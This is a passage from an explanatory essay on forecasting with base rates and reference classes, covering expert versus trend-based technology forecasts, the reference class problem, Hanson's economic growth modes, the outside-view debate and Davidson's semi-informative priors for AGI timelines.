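If a share b of the cases changes and the forecaster gives every case the probability b, the expected score is b × (1 − b). Over 25 years, 9 of the 40 border questions ended in a change, so the score is 0.225 × 0.775, or 0.17. To beat that score, a forecaster has to tell which borders are more likely to change.

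Both experts and non-experts beat the flat base rate, even though it had the benefit of hindsight, except on nuclear weapons over five years. The experts were clearly better than the non-experts at forecasting nuclear weapons. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases in which a country acquired nuclear weapons and 9 percent to the rest, while the non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. Expertise made no difference to accuracy in the forecasts about borders.

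This is the strongest evidence here that knowledge of the particular case can improve a long-range forecast. But the flat base rate was easy to beat, because it gave Sweden the same chance of acquiring nuclear weapons as North Korea. A careful forecaster would use a narrower reference class. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few questions would be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether allies could reassure it, and whether outside pressure or help could make it stop. A forecaster who asks these questions is sorting countries into smaller reference classes, even if she never calculates a rate for any of them.

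The evidence is also thin. All the nuclear successes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, which the researchers counted as five cases because some appeared in both years' lists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to choose probabilities in 10-point steps, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects that would give people "a sporting chance", and they did not claim that the result would apply to faster or less familiar changes.

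Decades of accurate forecasts are also weak evidence of who has the right probability for a rare disaster that has not yet happened. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave, on average, a 5 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13 percent. No country used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the experts' average score for their 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

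### The falling cost of energy technologies

Technology forecasts are closer to the subject of transformative change, but they have often been poor. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that many experts' predictions of future cost and performance were inaccurate. The experts were also often seriously overconfident, giving ranges that missed the true value too often.

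A simple alternative is to extrapolate from past prices. The cost of many technologies has fallen by a fairly steady percentage each year, a generalization of Moore's law, which originally described computer chips. Wright's law links cost to total production instead of time. If costs fall by 20 percent whenever total production doubles, something that costs $100 now will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Nagy and colleagues tested such rules on past technologies in 2013 and concluded, in a passage that *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes, that "technological progress is forecastable".

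In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond asked how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Under this model, the best forecast extends the drift from the latest cost. Future shocks will push the cost off this path, and the forecaster may have misjudged the drift because she had only a limited number of years of data.

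In the simplest version, in which each year's shock is independent of the others, the variance of the error is

K² × (T + T²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, T is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year and so grows faster. When m is 10, the two terms are equal for a forecast ten years ahead, and the second is twice the first for a forecast twenty years ahead.

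Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by 10 percent a year for ten years, with yearly shocks of about 15 percent. The model's central forecast for next year is 90 percent of today's cost, with a roughly two in three chance that the cost will be between 77 and 105 percent. For ten years from now, the central forecast is 35 percent, and the corresponding range is 18 to 68 percent. A trend that looks smooth on a chart can therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about the cost a decade later.

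Farmer and Lafond then tested the model on historical data for 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what followed. They repeated this for many dates and periods. After they adjusted for the tendency of one year's shock to resemble the next and divided each error by its expected size, the errors followed much the same distribution across technologies. They could therefore attach a tested margin of error to a new forecast, and they used the method to forecast the price of solar modules and the chance that one technology would overtake another.

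This method makes its central forecast by extrapolating one technology's past trend. It uses the outside view for the margin of error, which the researchers checked against other technologies whose trends forecasters could have extended in the same way. For solar power, the margin in effect reflects how far prices usually strayed from similar extrapolations. Its reliability depends on which technologies are in the comparison class. Technologies that failed early rarely leave a long price record, so a class of technologies with good records may make progress look steadier than it is.

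Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked statistical and expert forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. The statistical forecasts applied Moore's law or Wright's law from various past years. The expert forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers interview specialists and record a range of possible costs with probabilities. Overall, the statistical models' ranges contained the true cost more often, and their central forecasts were closer to it.

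All the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that government policies and other social and market forces changed the energy sector during those years. Trend forecasts assume that the future will resemble the past, but progress was faster than past trends implied. The models seem to have performed as well as they did partly because they allowed for more uncertainty. In forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

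The six technologies share the same policies and suppliers, so their results are not independent tests. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from the Italian climate research center CMCC, includes the researchers' warning that they studied only one period and a group of related technologies. The study also compared statistical methods with expert judgment, which is not quite the same as comparing base rates with scenarios. The experts may have extended trends mentally, and they did not necessarily write out how costs would fall.

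*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), by Rupert Way, Farmer and others, argues that the models behind published energy scenarios have consistently overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how fast it would spread. Way and his colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and none was above 6 percent. The cost actually fell by about 15 percent a year. At that rate, it falls by about four-fifths in ten years, compared with less than a quarter at 2.6 percent.

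Thousands of projections all overestimated the cost of solar power, even though writing many scenarios is supposed to protect planners from relying on a single forecast. Some of the models limited how cheap solar power could become or how fast it could grow, so varying the other assumptions could not produce results beyond those limits. Extending the earlier trend in solar costs would have been more accurate.

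The comparison is a little unfair to scenarios, because solar power is famous for having become cheap. A critic could make trend extrapolation look bad by picking a technology that stalled, so hindcasts over many technologies are better evidence. Many energy scenarios were also meant to explore policies rather than predict prices, although their users still needed plausible costs to compare policies.

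Way and colleagues made new probabilistic forecasts for solar power, wind, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. It is too early to score most of these forecasts. Solar modules have continued to get cheaper, and the International Energy Agency reported that their spot price fell by almost half in 2023. That drop is consistent with a continuing decline, but part of it may be temporary because manufacturers had built far more factories than they needed.

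The 2030 forecasts by Meng and colleagues should give a clearer test, because they cover ten technologies and the two methods disagree in a consistent way. The models predict lower costs than the experts do for more modular technologies, which manufacturers can make in many small, similar units, and higher costs for less modular ones.

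## Which past cases count as similar?

Anyone forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons can see that Sweden and North Korea belong in different classes. On many questions, though, several classes seem reasonable but lead to very different forecasts, and the forecaster has to choose one before she can calculate a base rate.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 1866 the English logician John Venn illustrated it with a made-up example in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true without settling whether a doctor should send John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, to Madeira. Few people may belong to both groups, and anywhere from none to all of those few might benefit. Smith also belongs to countless other classes, such as those based on his age,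 job or diet. Probability theory has no rule for choosing which class's frequency to use in a calculation.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who have lived in Madeira, if there are enough of them. But a narrower class has fewer cases, so the rule depends on how many are enough. The rule also doesn't help when two classes overlap and nobody has records for the overlap.

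*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle of this kind. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 10 paid to get in. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he paid is 1 percent judging by the whole crowd, 90 percent judging by the scouts and 67 percent judging by the Canadians. These particular numbers imply that Alfred paid. If he had not, the nine other scouts and the two other Canadians must have, which would make eleven payers instead of ten. If eleven people had paid, the numbers would not determine whether Alfred was one of them, and we would have to choose which group to judge him by.

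Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem also arises for definitions of probability other than frequency, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it affected only the frequency definition. A theory can avoid the problem by letting people believe whatever they like, as long as their beliefs are consistent, but then it gives them little guidance. Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as relative to some condition. Alfred then has one probability of having paid given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, and neither is *the* probability. Hájek conceded that people must still work out which of the two to act on.

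Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions and can check them. Suppose two hospitals use different models to predict which patients will return within 12 weeks, and both models have good overall records. An analyst can take all the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher chance than the second, and count how many returned. The count can't match both models, so at least one is wrong and the analyst can correct it. After enough rounds, the two models' predictions can differ much for only a few patients. The predictions for any one patient could still be far apart, and a forecaster asking about a single historical event has only one case to check.

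### A class with no successes

In January 2010, a blogger writing as taw used a base rate to judge the idea that machine intelligence will abruptly transform the world. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw grouped this idea with all earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said that none of those had come true. On that basis, taw gave it a very low probability and invited readers to find a class that would support a higher one.

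taw did not list the members of the class or explain what would count as a success. Someone who said in 1780 that steam engines would bring a new world was arguably right. Predictions of the end of the world have a different problem, because nobody would be left to record a success. And even a real record of zero does not imply a probability of zero. If n independent cases have all failed, a success rate of up to roughly 3/n is still compatible with the record, by the usual 5 percent standard. That is 15 percent after 20 failures and 1 percent after 300. Prophets often borrow from one another, so 300 prophecies may be worth far fewer than 300 independent cases.

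taw had dismissed cryonics in the same way, by grouping it with everything else that has promised eternal life. A reader called RolfAndreassen proposed a different class: technologies that let people recover from what doctors once considered irreversible death. Heart transplants and CPR belong to it, and they work. He then criticized his own suggestion, because his examples all involved the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain.

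Another reader, Roko, explained that reference classes work because things that look alike usually also share hidden features, which determine what happens to them. But a forecaster choosing a class has to guess which similarities matter. Cryonics, for example, resembles a religion in what it promises and surgery in the scientific theory behind it.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000) had chosen a different class for the same question, times when economic growth suddenly sped up. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he used estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that time, he estimated output from population, assuming that people lived near subsistence. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, fit the record well. Before them he placed the growth of animal brains, as a rough guide to what preceded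 the economy.

| Mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The date for industry is so late because, in this model, the shift from farming to industry was slow and still under way in 2000, when the world economy was doubling about every 15 years.

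Hanson then assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each of them gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67-million-fold in a year. To estimate the date, he counted how many times output had doubled in each mode. Industry had already produced more doublings than hunting or farming, so by that measure the next speed-up was overdue. If industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the speed-up comes in 2072. He concluded that it would probably come within a century, if faster modes are possible. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" this.

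Hanson's figure of about two weeks depends heavily on how he modeled past growth. He also fitted a sum of four exponentials, including an extra one between farming and industry that he found hard to interpret. This model fit almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but it put the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. He then fitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict the next hundred years. World output grew 37-fold over that period, while the four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth and the three-mode model, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold.

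In 2008 Hanson retold the argument for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with rounder numbers. Growth had sped up about 250 times with farming and 60 times with industry, so he reasoned that a similar jump would soon take an economy that doubled every 15 years to doubling every week to month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson also used economic theory to identify the jump's likely cause. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he argued that only something that replaces human labor could speed up the whole economy so much, and that factories could make machine workers far faster than parents and schools can raise human ones.

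Others have found different patterns in the same history. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, listed successive doublings of world output since the year 0 in *Hyperbolic growth*. The first took 1,000 years and the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40, which looks more like continuous acceleration than a few jumps. The acceleration stopped in the second half of the twentieth century, when doublings lengthened from 15 years to 20 or more. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts considers it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the recent stagnation. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity grows by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. If so, its percentage growth tends to fall over time, and a sudden jump would break the pattern.

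Better statistics might rule out some of these patterns, but few researchers have tried. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's review *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that hardly anyone in this literature, including Hanson, systematically measures how well a model fits.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that taw's skepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said had a success rate of zero. Then he wrote "PONG". A month later, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and offered another reference class. He grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and concluded that anyone who expects things to go on as before will look far too conservative.

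He mentioned this class to show that each one would look right only after the fact, not because he wanted anyone to accept it. If an AI rapidly improves itself, people will say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they will compare it to farming, and if nothing happens, to failed prophecies. None of these comparisons helps anyone decide beforehand. As in 2005, he suspected that people choose a class to support a conclusion they already hold.

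Yudkowsky also argued that people were relying on the prestige of experiments on a much easier kind of problem. In one experiment, students who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and students without such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Students forecasting their own work do well to consider only when they finished last time, because each new task resembles the earlier ones. In Yudkowsky's view, that is no reason to consider only past cases when those cases are brains, hunting, farming and industry.

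Yudkowsky made a related objection in 2008 in an imaginary dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and stays out. Both comparisons rest on surface likeness and give no information about what happens inside a dying body. The opponent suggests that when people cannot agree on what resembles what, the outside view has probably stopped being useful. He says arguments about mechanisms can at least be tested, since engineers can predict how a new kind of bridge will behave from what they know about its parts.

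Hanson had anticipated part of this in a June 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes. He wrote that people who reject the outside view usually explain why their own case is exceptional, as investors did when they said the old rules no longer applied to internet companies. He recommended keeping "a wary open mind" about such claims. After Yudkowsky accused him of trying to end the conversation, Hanson replied that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to end the conversation, but said he had done so in the 2008 post. Hanson suggested comparing the track records of the concepts each of them relied on, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

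Hanson is right that people planning projects have often been wrong to claim that their case is an exception. But his own forecast about machine intelligence needs an exception too. The world economy grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, so a forecaster who used those decades as her reference class would say that Hanson was the one claiming that this time is different. His warning is a good reason to ask for evidence, but we can't use it to decide which forecaster is claiming an exception.

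### Should forecasters drop the term?

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the year-by-year AI story *What 2026 Looks Like*, listed things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting an estimate by feel to correct for bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive was on both this list and his list of inside views.

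Kokotajlo thought most of these methods were useful in the right place, but he objected to people crediting all of them with the results of experiments that had tested only one. For example, someone who distrusts a forecast because it sounds like science fiction may be right, but studies of how long projects take don't support her reasoning. Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method instead. Yudkowsky feared that they would relabel everything "reference class forecasting". He suggested calling an argument an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than the past cases differ from one another.

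Garfinkel defended the term "outside view". In his experience, people usually made clear which kind they meant, and most of the methods on the list were alike in relying on statistics or the record of similar claims rather than on a causal model of the thing itself. He preferred to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" so that nobody would assume there was only one. He thought that if people were giving such arguments too much weight, critics should say so directly.

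One of Garfinkel's examples shows how an informal class can be useful. Some people had argued that AI had just reached insect-level intelligence, at about the time computers matched the processing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive once computers matched a human brain. Garfinkel pointed out that experts had made similar comparisons before. Around 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec thought that machines had recently reached insect level, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated the same achievement to the 1970s. A handful of earlier claims isn't enough to estimate a probability, but it is a good reason to doubt that anyone can recognize insect-level intelligence.

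Garfinkel also noted that entrants in forecasting tournaments have to choose among many possible reference classes for every question, and that good forecasters still do well. This is fair evidence that sensible people can often choose a class that works. But tournament questions usually have many precedents and are resolved quickly. Kokotajlo's advice is still worth following when a lot depends on the forecast, because readers can't judge the evidence for a method without knowing which method the forecaster used.

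### Testing a class

A forecaster can trust a reference class more if she chose it before she knew its result, if it has enough cases, if the same process produces the outcome in each case, and if it would have predicted the outcomes of cases she set aside.

Choosing the class first is mostly a matter of procedure. Someone forecasting fusion power could write down a rule, such as every method of generating electricity that engineers have demonstrated since 1900, and ask a colleague who doesn't know her opinion to list the members. She would find out how long each took to reach the grid only after the list was complete. taw announced the class and its success rate together, and Yudkowsky picked his class to make a point. Hanson started from a published series, which is better, but he chose the number of modes by how well they fit.

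How many cases are enough depends on how precise the answer has to be. If a new case comes from the same process as n earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when someone ranks them all by size. It falls outside the earlier range if it is either the smallest or the largest, so the chance of that is

2 / (n + 1)

The chance that the next case falls outside the range of past cases is about 10 percent with 20 past cases, but 50 percent with Hanson's three speed-ups. Even if everything else in his argument were correct, the next doubling time would have only an even chance of falling between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

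To check whether cases share a process, the forecaster has to ask what causes the outcome and whether those causes are present in every case. This takes some inside-view reasoning and can't be done by counting. Curriculum teams clearly share a process, since they all depend on busy volunteers and slow ministries. In Hanson's class, farming and industry both spread because people copied methods that worked, but animal brains grew through natural selection. Leaving out the jump from brains to hunting makes the class more uniform, but only two speed-ups then remain, so the chance that the next one falls outside their range rises to two-thirds.

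Held-out cases provide the most convincing test. Hanson tried one by predicting from data up to 1900, but this tested growth within the industrial era, not the arrival of a new growth mode. A better test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 applying his reasoning to the end of farming. Using his fitted figures, she would predict a new doubling time of 3.7 to 6 years. This is close to the 6.3 years his model gives for industry, although the actual economy has never doubled that fast. Her predicted date for the transition would be much less accurate. Hunting lasted about nine doublings, and nine doublings of a farming economy take about 8,000 years, so she would expect industry to take over after the year 3200. Hanson found the same weakness in his own test and called his timing estimates less reliable than his growth rates.

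He later looked at older evidence in *Testing My Growth Model*, where he noted that his model did not allow for the sudden leap in human behavior that many archaeologists had placed around 50,000 years ago. Newer finds suggested that the change was gradual, including signs that people were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. These finds could have contradicted the model but were consistent with it. The model's forecast of a jump "within a century or so" is much harder to test, as one reader complained, because nearly everyone who hears it will die before it can be proved wrong.

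None of the three classes passes every test for machine intelligence, though Hanson's comes closest. It supports the conclusion that growth has sped up enormously at least twice and could do so again, but it doesn't support predicting a doubling time measured in weeks or a date for the next speedup.

### When several classes pass

On more ordinary questions, two or three classes may pass and still disagree. If one lies inside another, the forecaster does not have to choose between them. Suppose that 40 percent of all new ways of generating electricity reached the grid within 30 years of a first demonstration, but that only one of the eight that needed very large plants did. The small class is closer to fusion, and the large one has more data. Statisticians often combine the two like this:

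estimate = (n × narrow rate + k × broad rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class, and k is the weight given to the broad rate, measured in narrow cases. If k is 8, the estimate is (8 × 12.5 + 8 × 40) / 16, or about 26 percent. The narrow rate counts for more as the narrow class grows. The forecaster can choose k by checking which value would have worked best on past cases, and she should fix k before seeing the estimate it gives for fusion.

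Classes that overlap only partly are harder to combine. The best way to weight them is by how well each has predicted held-out cases. Without such a record, an equal average is a reasonable start, but two classes that share most of their members should count as little more than one. The forecaster should report the separate answers as well as the average. If one class gives fusion a 30 percent chance and another gives it 60, reporting only 45 percent hides that the choice of class matters more than anything else in the forecast. Sometimes the disagreement makes no practical difference. An electricity company that would prepare for fusion at any probability above 20 percent can start preparing without deciding which class is right.

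## Can base rates say anything about a technology that does not exist yet?

An electricity company can look up how long other power sources took to reach the grid. For a technology with no close predecessor, a forecaster may be able to count only the years in which people have tried and failed to build it. The blogger taw inferred a probability close to zero from a record with no successes. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a less drastic way to use such a record.

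### Laplace's rule

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that a sunrise has the same unknown chance every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If s of n trials have succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

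The rule works as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before she started counting. After three sunrises, she gives the next one a probability of 4/5 instead of 1. After three failed attempts at something else, she gives the next attempt a 1/5 probability of success instead of zero.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Tom Davidson worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that wanted to know when AGI might arrive. He counted 64 failed years up to 2020, because AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036.

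Before any trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of m/(m + 1) to at least one success in the first m. It would therefore have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance in their first ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have started much lower. Because the rule starts too high, its estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

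The answer also depends on what counts as a trial, and research has no natural unit like the day for sunrises. If a trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five trials and the chance of success in that decade is 83 percent. If a trial lasts a month, the decade contains 120 trials and the chance is 99 percent.

People who don't know Laplace's work make a similar mistake when they assume that something will probably last about as long as it already has. By that reasoning, a building that opened a month ago will probably come down in about another month. We expect it to stand much longer because we know how long other buildings last. The rule of thumb works better for something that has already lasted far longer than anyone expected, because its own history then matters more than the initial guess.

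### A more realistic starting point

Davidson kept Laplace's method of lowering the probability of success after each failure but replaced the starting probability. He called the results semi-informative priors because he used general knowledge about research projects but left out how AI works and what it can already do. The forecaster chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial is to succeed, and how quickly to lower that probability as failures accumulate.

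If the first trial has a probability of 1/N, then at the speed Davidson usually assumes, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n)

This is Laplace's rule with one imaginary success and N − 1 imaginary failures. The larger N is, the less each real failure lowers the estimate. Suppose a traveler lands in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she began with a 1 in 2 chance of rain each day, her estimate should fall to 1 in 12. If she began with 1 in 50, it should fall only to 1 in 60.

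The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

With a first-trial chance of 1/300 and 65 years of failure so far, the formula gives a 15/379 chance, or about 4 percent, that AGI arrives in the next 15 years. Davidson counts 64 failed years and 16 still to come, which gives 4.2 percent.

The decades of failure lower the yearly chance in this calculation only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365. If the forecaster had ignored them, she would have arrived at about 5 percent for the next 15 years instead of about 4. Someone who puts the chance well below 4 percent therefore can't rely mainly on past failures. She must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take many centuries.

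### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson compared AGI with four classes and used each to suggest a value or a limit for the first-trial chance.

He thought the most relevant class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he assumed a lower success rate for AGI, a 25 percent chance in the first 100 years of work, which corresponds to 1 in 300. A more optimistic assumption, a 50 percent chance in 50 years, gives about 1 in 50.

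Past technologies that transformed work and society suggest an upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI. If there have been two of them, and they are more likely when technology is advancing quickly, the yearly chance of another is about 1 in 130. The next one might not be AGI, so the chance of AGI should be lower. Davidson also considered giving the same yearly odds as AGI to every transformative technology that scientists were pursuing in 2020. If those odds were much above 1 in 100, he would have to expect an implausible number of the technologies to arrive within a decade.

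The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures, the class he thought least relevant. An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year, but building AGI may have little in common with proving a theorem.

He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value, and called all these arguments fairly weak. Using several reference classes keeps the forecast from depending on just one, but the forecaster still has to decide which are relevant.

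### The 2021 estimates

The published central estimates were 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, adds 13 percent by 2060 in his summary, *AI Timelines*. All three estimates date from 2021 and depend on what people then expected about research and computing.

The estimate for 2036 is about twice the worked case's 4 percent because the worked case counts calendar years, which ignore how fast AI research was growing. To account for that growth, Davidson instead defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. He assumed that this total was growing by 11 percent a year, based on the number of published papers, and that a typical field would grow by 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014.

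A total growing by 11 percent a year passes through about two and a half times as many 1 percent steps as one growing by 4.3 percent, so the 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 ordinary years of research, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The formula then gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8 percent. Faster growth lowers the estimate by giving past failures more weight, but raises it by more because it adds research years to the period ahead.

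Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. The price of computation had fallen 100-billion-fold since 1956, and companies were spending more on it, so many such trials seemed likely by 2036. This gave a central estimate of 15 percent. To calculate it, he had to judge how much computation is equivalent to a year of research, or compare AI with the computation in a human childhood or in all of evolution. He acknowledged that the biological comparisons departed somewhat from the spirit of an outside view.

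The table shows how the chance of AGI by 2036 changes with the inputs. The last two columns both use a high first-trial chance, but the last starts the count in 2000, when, by some estimates, a computer comparable to the brain first became affordable.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
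| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30 percent and put the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI by 2020 seem likely, since AGI had not arrived by then. The estimated probability of AGI by 2036 ranged from 1 percent with cautious inputs throughout to 18 percent with aggressive ones. For AGI by 2100, the range was 5 to 35 percent.

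The boom in AI research mainly makes success come sooner, so counting effort instead of years makes much less difference by the end of the century. The worked case with calendar years alone gives an 18 percent chance by 2100, close to the published 20 percent. The gap is small partly because the overall estimate allows for AGI being impossible, and partly because the number of researchers cannot keep growing by 11 percent a year.

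An earlier starting date changes the estimate little if early years count for less than modern ones. They arguably should, because a year in the Bronze Age produced far less new technology than a year in the twentieth century. Davidson tried a starting date of 5000 BC, on the grounds that people could be said to have been trying to automate their work since then. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimated chance by 2036 stayed close to 3 percent. If every year counted equally, the chance would fall to 0.2 percent.

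Other assumptions were soon outdated. His conservative case assumed that the most expensive training run, in which developers fit an AI system to data, would cost $100 million by 2036. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that. In one version of the calculation, raising the assumed spending in 2036 from $100 million to $100 billion increases the estimate from 7 percent to 13 percent.

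The framework also gives too much probability to the next few years, because it excludes evidence about how capable AI systems are. Someone who was sure in 2021 that AGI was at least five years away could have counted the years to 2025 in advance as years without AGI. This would have lowered the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 percent to 4.6 percent.

### When several things are missing

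AGI could not have arrived in 1957, because too much had to come first. A model that treats every year as an identical attempt does not account for this. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25 percent. Requiring two breakthroughs raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9 percent. The extra requirements made success less likely in the early decades, so more of the fixed 25 percent fell in the later ones.

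This version assumes that the forecaster has no idea how many breakthroughs remain. Suppose instead she knows that three are still missing after 64 years of work on each. Even under Laplace's rule, which gives each a 20 percent chance by 2036, the chance of all three is only 0.8 percent if they are independent. One piece of knowledge about the state of the technology can therefore change the forecast more than a careful choice of prior. But the calculation can also mislead, because the breakthroughs, like Shell's oil regions, are probably not independent.

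### How often does technology jump?

Past cases might also help predict how suddenly a new technology will change things. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 measures of technological progress, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building. It measured each jump by how many years it put progress ahead of the earlier trend. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

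Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. Some of these trends were too irregular to predict the next value from. Only ten events caused clear breaks of a century or more, and they affected 12 of the trends. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced the speed of sending a message across the ocean by about 2,000 years. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per unit of weight by about 7,000 years.

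Some famous inventions hardly show up in the trends they affected. Penicillin did not suddenly reduce American deaths from syphilis by as much as ten years of progress at the earlier rate would have. AlexNet, the program whose success in 2012 drew wide attention to a new approach to AI, did not cause a jump of that size in the error rate for recognizing images. Computer chess also improved without such a jump from 1984 to 2018.

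These figures are not a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how they collected about ninety suggestions of possibly abrupt changes and then found metrics for them. AI Impacts therefore treats the frequencies as a loose upper bound. On average, a trend had about one clear jump of at least a century's progress per thousand years of records, though many of the early records are poor.

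The size of a jump also depends on the measure and on the curve fitted to earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating in a particular way. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly in energy per dollar. A forecaster who predicts that AI will jump has to specify the measure and the trend it will depart from.

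Even so, the count is enough to reject the claim that a century's progress never arrives at once. It gives little reason to expect such a jump by default, because clear jumps were uncommon even among trends chosen as likely to have them. It also doesn't show when a jump will come, so it can't replace an estimate of the date.

### The record of people who predicted the future

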